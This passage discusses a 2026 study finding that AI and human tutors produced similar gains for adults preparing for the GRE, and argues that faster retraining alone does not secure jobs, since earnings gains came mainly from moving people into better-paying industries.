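*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for adults studying material from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. That suggests AI could relieve a shortage of tutors if many people needed to retrain at once. But none of these trials measured whether anyone found a job sooner. Even if AI shortened a course, the trainee would still need an employer, and the best retraining programmes raised earnings largely by getting people into better-paying industries.
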